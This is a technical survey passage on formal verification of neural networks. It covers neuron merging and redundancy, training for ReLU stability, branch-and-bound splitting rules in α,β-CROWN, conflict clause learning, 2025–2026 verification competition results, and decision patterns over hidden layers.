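*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool designed for cases where engineers prune and retrain a validated network before deploying it. VeryDiff uses zonotopes to track the differences between the two networks. Its guarantee depends on the network's confidence, which lets it cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen inputs. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was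 more than 300-fold.

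## Which networks can be abstracted: width, redundancy and training

A network can shrink only if some of its neurons are redundant, and the word has at least three meanings. The neuron v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), from the three-neuron network y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃, can illustrate all of them:

- Redundant on data: if x₁ is at most 2x₂ in every sample input, v₁ outputs zero on all the samples, and deleting it changes nothing there.
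- Redundant over a region: if both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, v₁ is zero at every point, including points that nobody has sampled.
- Redundant with respect to a property: if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, v₁ can reach 1 and does affect the output. Merging it with v₃ by the one-sided rule still proves y ≤ 40, but the resulting bound of 34 is too loose to prove y ≤ 32, although that is also true.

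A neuron that is redundant over a region is redundant on any samples from it, but one that is redundant on samples may not be redundant over the whole region. When redundancy is defined with respect to a property, the abstraction can change the network's output, as long as the error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds. Published reduction rates vary widely, partly because they measure different kinds of redundancy.

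### Width and depth

To measure redundancy on data, Ashok and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks of several shapes and merged neurons by clustering, allowing accuracy on separate test images to fall by at most 1%. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Neurons removed | Accuracy lost | Average neurons left per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 15.5% | 0.40% | 85 |
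| 4 × 100 | 15.5% | 0.41% | 85 |
| 5 × 100 | 21.2% | 0.21% | 79 |
| 6 × 100 | 13.3% | 0.10% | 87 |
| 6 × 50 | 5.7% | 0.10% | 47 |
| 6 × 200 | 30.2% | 0.10% | 140 |
| 6 × 300 | 39.9% | 0.20% | 180 |
| 6 × 1000 | 61.7% | 0.01% | 383 |

Adding layers has no clear effect, but wider layers allow far more merging. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons and that the rest are surplus. If so, the last column should level off, but it doesn't. However, the widest network had lost almost none of the accuracy it was allowed to lose, so the search may have stopped too early. In another test, they merged neurons until accuracy was about 95%. The last three layers shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500, which fits the conjecture better.

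Much less merging is possible if the clustering must have error bounds. Ladner and Althoff estimate that 80% to 90% of the neurons then remain. For the 6 × 300 network, clustering removed 39.9% of the neurons on data, but the flawed lifting method failed for most images with only 18.1% removed.

Redundancy over a region isn't always rare, however. Ladner and Althoff's sound method reduced networks of similar shapes about as much as clustering had on data. But they used a perturbation of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one grey level, so the region contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store.

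### The region and the property

Fewer neurons can be removed when the region is larger. The next table shows the share of neurons left in two of Ladner and Althoff's MNIST networks, each with six layers of 200 neurons, at a tolerance of 0.01. At least 99% of the proofs still succeeded in every case.

| Perturbation | In grey levels | ReLU network | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 28% | 28% |
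| 0.002 | 0.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 55% | 37% |

A larger region hurts the ReLU network most because its reduction relies on neurons that are always off, and the additional inputs could turn some of them on.

ACAS Xu is a poor test of merging for this reason and because its networks are small. Their hidden layers have the same shape as those of the MNIST network that clustering shrank by only 5.7%. Ashok and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their experiments partly because the architecture can't be scaled up, and they expect abstraction to be useful only in large networks.

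Elboher and colleagues' final abstract networks for ACAS Xu averaged 104 neurons for robustness queries and 385 for the two domain-specific properties. The original networks were the same, so the difference must come from the properties and regions. Saying that a network "can be reduced by two thirds" therefore means little without specifying the region and property.

### Training for stable neurons

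The shape of a network and the size of the region don't fully explain how many neurons an abstraction keeps. With a perturbation of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff kept at most about 15% of the neurons in MNIST networks with layers of 256 neurons. The ReLU network in the table kept 55% with a perturbation of 0.005 and the same tolerance. The weights, which depend on training, must account for much of this difference.

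In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) made networks easier to verify by training them to have few nonzero weights, which simplifies the verifier's linear constraints, and few unstable neurons, which reduces the number of cases it must consider. They note that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

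To encourage stability, they compute bounds l and u on each neuron's input during training and add the term −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so the term is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for a very stable one. It is steepest at l·u = −1 and almost flat for much lower values, so it acts mainly on neurons that are close to stable.

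The table shows the effect of adding one technique after another on MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.1. All the networks had adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network.

| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| Plus a penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 |
| Plus setting tiny weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 |
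| Plus replacing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| Plus the stability term | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 |

The first row's average time isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from 100 images with an hour each, while the others come from 10,000 images with two minutes each. The increase in proofs is still very large for a loss of 0.17 percentage points in accuracy.

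The stability term reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation of 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20%, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 40% and accuracy under a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%. The network became easier to verify but, judging by attacks, less robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

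### Certified training and newer results

Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each training example, and its loss penalizes the worst case that these bounds allow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods are built around interval bounds. In each layer, the half-width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the previous layer's half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Training therefore favours small weights and narrow intervals, which are less likely to contain zero.

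In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) compared several training methods on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of 2/255. Their own method, grafting, replaces selected unstable ReLUs with straight lines and then trains the network further.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Verification time (seconds) |
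|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 134 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 61.5% | 49.5% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.5% | 57.0% | 7.4% | 17 |
| CTBench | 71.0% | 58.3% | 5.7% | 6.9 |
| Grafting | 73.2% | 51.6% | 5.1% | 29 |

Plain interval training left the fewest unstable neurons, but verifiers proved robustness on more images for networks trained with MTL-IBP and CTBench, two newer forms of certified training. Too much stability makes the classifier less accurate, and an image can count as proved robust only if the network classifies it correctly.

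The verifier could prove robustness for only 0.2% of images on an adversarially trained network with 17 million parameters. Han and Kim raised this to 51.4% by combining grafting with a stability term and sparser weights, but test accuracy fell from 90% to 69%.

Stability is hardest to achieve over a network's whole input range. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained small networks to imitate mathematical functions and used a solver to find their minimum. For one function, all 125 neurons of the deepest network were unstable without a penalty, and the solver reached its 30-minute limit. A mild penalty on the width of the intervals reduced the number of unstable neurons to 79 and the solver's time to 1.7 seconds. Averaged over three functions, this penalty also made the deepest networks slightly more accurate. With a penalty ten times as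 strong, 51 neurons were unstable and the solver took 0.23 seconds, but the average error was 75% higher than without a penalty.

Tsay also tried a penalty that only tightens the linear relaxation. It left all 125 neurons unstable, but at the stronger setting the solver finished in 33 seconds. The number of unstable neurons is therefore an incomplete measure of how hard a network is to verify.

These experiments measured how fast a solver or verifier runs, not how many neurons can merge. Stable neurons clearly help with exact reduction, which deletes or folds them. Sparse weights may make merging worse. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each neuron has only one nonzero weight, but the one-sided rule keeps the larger weight from each input. The merged network is therefore 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which can reach 4. Training networks to merge well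 would instead require making neurons' weights nearly proportional.

### Stability across many queries

A reduced network is more useful if many queries can share it, which requires the same neurons to be redundant in all of them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related property, stability, in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each of 100 images per network, they generated 1,000 queries in which between 1 and 30 random pixels could change arbitrarily, and counted the neurons that were stable in most or all of them.

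The number of first-layer neurons that stayed stable across the queries usually dropped quickly as the required number of queries rose. It dropped much less in later layers. A reduction shared by all the queries would therefore have to keep many first-layer neurons or accept a large error in that layer.

Das and colleagues reused proofs through templates. A template is a list of intervals for one layer from which the verifier has already proved the property, so any query whose intervals at that layer fit inside it needs no further verification. Templates generally covered more queries on networks with certified training than on those with standard or adversarial training. In a later test on CIFAR-10, automatically chosen templates covered 68% of queries for one network with certified training and none for one with standard training, though the networks also differed in size.

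In the early layers of the standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons were jointly stable across queries, yet few queries fitted the templates. A neuron can be always on for two queries and still take very different values in each.

### The objection from superposition

Interpretability researchers have proposed that networks store more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Each feature is spread over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features. This causes little interference if most features are rare, because few of them are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, two neurons that behave similarly on most inputs may differ on a few inputs where the difference matters.

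Suppose a is a common feature, b and c are rare ones, and all three are nonnegative. Two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + c), and the next layer uses h₁ − h₂, which equals b − c. If b and c are absent from the samples, the two neurons have identical outputs on them. Clustering then merges the neurons, their outgoing weights cancel, and the network no longer responds to b or c. If b occurs in one input in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if it does, one unusual example will hardly affect the clustering or the measured accuracy.

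Methods that use bounds over a region remain sound under superposition because, if the region allows b to vary, the bounds on h₁ include b's effect. As a result, either fewer neurons can merge or the error grows.

Researchers have produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with many rare features. The evidence for it in networks built for verification is indirect. Chau and colleagues found that ordinary test images sometimes caused larger errors in merged neurons than any training image had, as one would expect if neurons differ on uncommon inputs. The unstable neurons in the first layers of Das and colleagues' networks also varied between queries, but a simpler explanation is that each query changed different pixels.

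However, clustering removed 62% of the neurons from the widest MNIST network with almost no loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also replaced ReLUs with zero if they were active on fewer than 10% of training images, and accuracy barely changed. These results are limited evidence, because damage to rare features might not show up in average accuracy. Ladner and Althoff's reductions are better evidence, because their bounds cover every input in the region. A feature that is absent from an image will often be absent from nearby inputs too, so the neurons that respond only to it stay off and can be deleted. Superposition may therefore be a minor obstacle to reducing a network for one small region, but a serious obstacle to building a merged network for all inputs.

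An MNIST network with 6,000 hidden neurons for ten digits may have more neurons than useful features, in which case it wouldn't need superposition. Superposition is more likely in large language models, so results on digit classifiers are a poor guide to how well a language model's neurons would merge.

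## Branch and bound as a form of abstraction refinement

Merging makes a network smaller, but the number of cases a verifier may have to consider depends on the unstable neurons. The leading complete verifiers keep every neuron and relax only the description of what the unstable ones compute. If this relaxation is too loose for a proof, they split the query into two cases by the sign of one unstable neuron's input and try again on each. This procedure, called branch and bound, is a form of abstraction refinement in which the relaxation is the abstraction and the sign of a neuron's input is the predicate. However, most versions do not use spurious counterexamples.

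### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The exact output h = max(0, z) follows a bent line. The relaxation allows every pair of z and h in the triangle around the bend:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third condition keeps the output on or below the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The triangle contains every true output, so the relaxation is sound.

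Fast verifiers simplify this further by replacing the two lower edges with a single line, h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the network's output, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It then substitutes the upper line for each unstable neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each with a negative weight. Repeating this for the earlier layers gives a linear function of the network's inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because each input takes its upper or lower limit depending on the sign of its coefficient.

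For y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, the two upper lines are (2x + 2)/3 and (2 − x)/3, so y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 + 2(2 − x)/3 = 2, which is the true maximum. Interval bounds gave 4. The lines keep each neuron's dependence on x, so the x terms cancel in the sum.

The relaxation is not always exact. Consider y = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.2. The upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2, so the bound is

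y ≤ (x + 1) − 4α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side can reach 2 with α = 0 and 6 with α = 1. With α = 1/4 it is 1.5 for every x. No choice of α does better, because the term containing α vanishes at x = 0.5 and leaves 1.5. The remaining error comes from the first neuron's upper line, which is 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the neuron's true output is 0.5. The weight of 2 doubles this gap of 0.25 to an error of 0.5.

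### Splitting on a sign

To remove the error, the verifier can split on the sign of the first neuron's input, which here is x itself.

- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x. The bound becomes 2x − 4α(x − 0.5), which equals 1 everywhere when α = 0.5.
- If x < 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.

Both bounds are below 1.2, so the property holds. In general, the verifier repeats these steps:

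1. Take an open case, starting with the whole query, and compute a bound on the output.
2. If the bound proves the property, close the case.
3. If not, test one or more inputs on the original network. If one violates the property, report it and stop.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two.

The property is proved when no open cases remain. Each split removes one unstable neuron from a case, so the splitting must end.

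A split can also tighten the bounds on other neurons. In the example, splitting on the sign of x − 0.5 would also have worked, because knowing that x ≤ 0.5 narrows the first neuron's range and lowers its upper line. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, added a method based on this effect to the verifier α,β-CROWN. The method uses linear constraints to discard parts of the region and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. According to the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues, it can reduce the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

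For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input region. For ACAS Xu, this produces predicates that people can understand, such as whether the other aircraft is nearer than some distance. Image networks have too many inputs for this to work well, so verifiers usually split on hidden neurons instead.

### Whether this is CEGAR

Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound should be reformulated as a CEGAR loop. The parts correspond closely:

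| Software CEGAR | Branch and bound |
|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the program | Triangles in place of unstable ReLUs |
| Abstract run that reaches an error | Input at which the bound allows a violation |
| Replay on the real program | Run of the original network on that input |
| New predicate, such as `new = old` | "This neuron's input is at least 0" |

One objection is that most rules for choosing a split ignore the counterexample. The simplest rule picks the neuron with the widest range. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while FSB tries out candidate splits and measures the improvement. All three are based on the case as a whole, not on the input where the proof failed. Li and colleagues call this refinement "blind" and propose making it counterexample-guided.

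Fixing the list of predicates in advance is also a disadvantage. A software tool can construct a predicate such as `new = old`, whereas branch and bound only selects from one sign predicate per unstable neuron. The fixed list guarantees that the refinement ends, but it may not include a more useful predicate, such as a comparison of two neurons' values.

The list also depends on how the network represents its function. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function. For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(x) equals x, so the neuron is stable and needs no split. ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2 also equals x, but it has two unstable neurons.

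A fixed list is possible only because a ReLU has a single bend. A sigmoid is curved throughout, so no finite number of splits makes it linear. A verifier therefore has to choose where to refine its bounds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a CEGAR method that refines piecewise-linear bounds on such S-shaped functions.

A third difference is that each split creates two subproblems, while a new program predicate adds detail to a single model. In the lock program, one path led back to the top of the loop with LOCK = 0, and the search detected that it had already explored that state. The two cases of a split never rejoin, so the verifier may prove the same fact in both.

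This difference is smaller than it seems, since k program predicates can also produce 2^k abstract states. Branch and bound also resembles lazy abstraction, since a verifier splits a neuron only in the case where the bound failed. Branch and bound seems to be a form of abstraction refinement, but only some splitting rules make it counterexample-guided.

### A counterexample from the linear bound

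Li and colleagues express the property as a margin m(x) that must stay positive, such as the correct class's score minus a rival's. The relaxation gives a linear lower bound, m(x) ≥ w·x + b. If the minimum of this bound over the input box is not positive, the tool takes the input x* where the minimum occurs. Each coordinate of x* is at its lower limit if its coefficient in w is nonnegative, and at its upper limit otherwise.

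This formula takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already calculated w. Li and colleagues considered two alternatives. Linear programming would find the worst point of the relaxation exactly, but it usually runs on the main processor and would slow down a verifier that handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Adversarial attacks are fast, but a failed attack doesn't return a violating input to guide the split.

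The tool then runs the original network on x*. If the property holds there, the counterexample is spurious, and the tool gives each unstable neuron a score:

- If A < 0, the score is |A| times the gap between the upper line and the true ReLU output at x*.
- If A ≥ 0, the score is zero.

Here A is the neuron's coefficient in the lower bound on the margin. When A is negative, the bound uses the neuron's upper line, which depends only on l and u. When A is positive, the bound uses the lower line, and the verifier can reduce the resulting error by adjusting α instead of splitting. In the example above, adjusting α lowered the bound from 2 to 1.5, but only a split could remove the error in the upper line.

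In Li and colleagues' two-neuron example, the gap at the counterexample is 1 for neuron A (range −2 to 18, input 8) and 2 for neuron B (range −4 to 4, input 0). If both coefficients are −1, the scores equal the gaps, so the tool splits B. Li and colleagues give both neurons a weight of +1, but both scores would then be zero under their formula. If A's coefficient were −3, its score would be 3 and the tool would split A instead.

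The example shows that width is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the tool needs a counterexample. The gap is always largest at z = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). This is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so a rule that compared the largest gaps would also choose B. The counterexample would matter if A's range started at −3, because A's largest gap would then be about 2.6, more than B's, but its gap at 8 would be only 1.4.

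The formula for x* also has weaknesses. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, so x* is always a corner of the input region. In the one-input example, the corners are −1 and 1. The first neuron's upper line touches the true ReLU at both, so the gap is zero and the score does not favor splitting the neuron that causes the error. At these corners, the looser linear bound allows a violation but the triangle relaxation does not.

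After some splits, x* may lie outside the case being examined, because its formula uses the box but not the signs already chosen. Li and colleagues describe x* as a proxy for the best counterexample. The proxy probably works better on images, where a corner of the box usually leaves most neurons somewhere inside their ranges.

### Results inside α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on four image classifiers. The table gives the means.

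| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, counterexample rule | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, counterexample rule | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

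A few hard queries account for most of the fall from 1,699 branches to 8 on CIFAR-10 Deep. The median was only 1 branch with BaBSR and 0 with the new rule, and the average time fell by 28%. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of queries, but its mean branch count was 58% higher because it did much worse on a few hard ones. Timeouts on that network rose from 3% to 4%.

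FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was fastest on three, although it does not use the counterexample. Trying out splits takes extra time, which made FSB the slowest rule on CIFAR-10 Deep, where there was little branching to save. The new rule is attractive mainly because it takes little compute and sometimes comes close to FSB.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of their score to see which ones mattered. These are the mean numbers of branches:

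| Version of the score | CIFAR-10 Deep | CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 8 | 52,884 |
| Gap at the centre of the region instead of at x* | 11 | 79,847 |
| Upper line's value at z = 0, with no reference to any input | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Gradient of the original network instead of A | 310,939 | 695,209 |

The second row is the best test of how much the counterexample helps. On CIFAR-10 Deep, replacing the counterexample with the centre of the region raised the mean only from 8 to 11, so nearly all the improvement over BaBSR remained. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the counterexample reduced branching by about a third, but the result was still worse than BaBSR's.

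The coefficient A mattered far more. The original network's gradient is zero for a neuron that is off at x*, so a rule based on that gradient misses the neuron even if its relaxation is causing the failure. A comes from the relaxation, so it can still reflect the neuron's influence.

Ignoring errors in the adjustable lower line also greatly reduced branching. Li and colleagues compared their one-sided score with one that counted errors in both lines. On queries that both versions solved, the one-sided score reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on CIFAR-10 Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The two-sided score needed fewer branches on only one query across the three networks. Knowing which errors the optimizer could not fix seems to have helped more than knowing where the proof had failed.

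### Learning from closed cases

A verifier can also learn from the cases it has closed. Suppose it has ruled out any violation with neuron a on, neuron b off and neuron c on, and the proof did not depend on b. Then no violation can have both a and c on, and the verifier can store the clause "a is off or c is off". Dropping b makes the result useful in the rest of the search, where every case differs from the closed one in the state of at least one of the three neurons. The clause also rules out the case with all three neurons on, and if the search later turns a on, it can turn c off immediately.

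Logic solvers use the same technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, and the verifier NeuralSAT applies it to networks. One part of NeuralSAT chooses signs and learns clauses, and another uses an abstraction of the network to check whether those signs are compatible with a violation.

α,β-CROWN uses a related method, BICCOS, which turns such facts into linear inequalities known as cutting planes. If p is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, the clause becomes p_a + p_c ≤ 1. A linear relaxation lets p take fractional values, so the inequality also excludes p_a = p_c = 0.9. It can therefore tighten a bound before the verifier has split either neuron.

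A learned clause, much like an interpolant in software, records why one case fails in a form general enough to rule out others. It also makes the fixed list of predicates less restrictive, because a clause can relate several neurons. The interpolant for the two-neuron network, "h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0", is a clause of this kind. The benefit depends on how many signs the verifier can drop from the clause. If a proof uses the sign of every neuron split so far, the clause rules out no other cases.

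### Competition results

α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou and colleagues note, and won again in 2026. The table shows the scores of the six leading tools in the main track of the 2026 competition. A tool can score up to 100 points per benchmark, which made the maximum 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
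| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 796 | 1,150 |
| CORA | 987 | 1,056 |

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. conclude that the best tools in both years combined GPU-computed linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, a new tool that came second in 2026, also uses adjustable ReLU relaxations and splitting on a GPU. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote it over two months for a team at Stony Brook University.

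Conflict learning has not been decisive so far. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, but wrong answers probably contributed. The 2026 results list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for it, and each wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for violations with an attack and then computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and handled fewer benchmarks.

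The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000, and the classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs, have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The largest is VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 150,000 inputs, but the benchmark has only 18 queries for it, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

A 2026 benchmark used six image classifiers with certified training, which is meant to make networks easier to verify. In preparatory runs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN still timed out on about 5% of 60,000 robustness queries, and on 14% of those for the worst network.

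Rankings also hide differences between tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the top verifiers complement each other strongly and that none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, for instance, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries the other did not.

None of the tool descriptions from 2025 or 2026 mentions merging neurons. CORA's entries in both years used zonotopes and split inputs and neurons, but their descriptions do not mention Ladner and Althoff's network reduction. Some tools refine an abstraction in other ways. NNV, for example, starts with a loose analysis and moves to more precise ones if the proof fails, ending with an exact method where possible.

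### Why relaxation overtook merging

Relaxation is often much more precise. For y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃, the three-neuron network used to illustrate merging, the triangle relaxation gives

y ≤ 20.2x₁ − 10.8x₂ + 10.8.

With both inputs between 0 and 1, this is at most 31, which is the true maximum. Merging all three neurons gave a bound of 48 with the one-sided rule and 60 with interval weights. Relaxation keeps each neuron's own weights, whereas merging gives the whole group a single set.

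Merging is also less useful when bounds are fast to compute. Computing them mostly involves matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform efficiently. Merging neurons to halve the size of a network makes each bound faster to compute but less precise. Less precise bounds may require more splits, and each additional level of splitting can double the number of cases. Merging can also reduce the number of unstable neurons, but only by losing precision that the proof may need.

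Branch and bound is easier to run in parallel than a merging loop because the verifier can process thousands of open cases at once. The loop's rounds have to run in sequence, since each refinement depends on the result of the last query. Splitting also preserves earlier results, because a closed case stays closed. After a merging loop refines the network, the verifier has to start again unless it can carry facts over, as residual reasoning does for some facts.

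Finally, relaxation applies to more networks and properties than one-sided merging does. α,β-CROWN handles sigmoid and tanh activations, pooling layers and Transformers, and its linear bounds work for any linear condition on the outputs. One-sided merging must re-sort the neurons for each property and relies on activation functions that never decrease.

These reasons explain why a team building a general-purpose verifier would choose relaxation, but they do not rule out merging as a first step before branch and bound, particularly for large networks with many similar neurons. The competition provides no evidence on that combination, because no entrant reported using it.

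## Predicates over hidden neurons found by machine

A branch-and-bound verifier fixes the signs of a few neurons in each case, and most of what it proves is useful only for the current query. Some researchers instead look for a list of signs that alone guarantee a particular output. An algorithm finds the list and a verifier proves that it is sufficient, so nobody has to know what the neurons represent.

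*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) defines a decision pattern as a list that requires some neurons to be on (output above zero) and others to be off (output zero), and leaves the rest free. The paper calls a pattern a layer property if it covers a single hidden layer and every input that satisfies it leads to the desired output.

### A proof cut at a hidden layer

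The running example in their paper is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)
- y₁ = g₁ − g₂ and y₂ = g₂ − g₁

Suppose x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 0, and we want to prove that y₁ > y₂. The predicate "g₁ is on and g₂ is off" cuts the proof in two:

1. The input region implies the predicate. In this region h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The input to g₁ is therefore at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·2 = 0.1, and the input to g₂ is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·2 = −0.3.
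2. The predicate implies the property. If g₂ is zero, y₁ − y₂ = 2g₁, which is positive because g₁ is on.

We can reuse the second half for other queries. If x₁ lies between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −3 and −2, then h₁ again lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ is zero. The predicate holds there too, so we only have to redo the first half.

A useful predicate has to be weak enough for the region to imply it and strong enough to imply the output property. "g₁ is on" would be easier to establish, but it is too weak for the second half of the proof, because it allows g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 2, which would violate the property. Those values can never occur together, since both neurons could be on only if h₂ were less than 2.5h₁ and also more than 5h₁. But the second half of the proof can't use that fact, because it comes from the layers before the cut, which that half does not include.

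### Mining patterns for ACAS Xu

To find candidate patterns, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs and record which neurons in one layer are on, along with the output. They train a decision tree, a classifier that applies one yes-or-no test at a time, to predict the output from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which is a list of neurons that must be on or off. They discard any pattern that a sample input contradicts, rank the rest by how many samples satisfy them, and pass the best to the verifier Reluplex.

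If Reluplex finds a counterexample, the tool adds to the pattern every neuron in the layer that had the same sign on all the samples satisfying it. If the proof still fails, the tool fixes the whole layer to match one sample, and if that fails too, it stops. As in the first experiments on the robot arm, the counterexample triggers the refinement but doesn't guide it.

On one ACAS Xu network, a pattern in the fifth hidden layer for the advisory "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs. Gopinath and colleagues used this pattern on three properties, each requiring that advisory throughout some region.

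| Property | Samples in the region that fit the pattern | Reluplex alone | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | No result in 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the first proof split fully into two steps. Proving that the region implies the pattern took two minutes, and proving that the pattern implies the advisory took five. For the other two properties, the pattern missed part of the region, so Gopinath and colleagues divided the region into many cases and ran them in parallel. Those times are not directly comparable with a single run of Reluplex.

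Even the clean cut needed a strengthened pattern that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, whereas a single comparison, `new = old`, was enough for the lock program.

### Patterns for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for one pattern per class across all the hidden layers. A neuron is included in a digit's pattern if it is on for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images, or off for at least that fraction. They tested this on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. The table shows how many of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 followed that digit's pattern.

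| δ | Images of a 1 | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering δ lets more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images satisfy all of it. At δ = 0.99, each neuron may differ from the pattern on up to 1% of the training images, but these images vary from neuron to neuron, and 16% of the test images violate the pattern in at least one neuron.

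For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input following this pattern as a 1. This single proof covers 84% of the test images of that digit. Robustness proofs around training images cover none, because even two images of the same digit differ by much more than the perturbations that verifiers usually handle.

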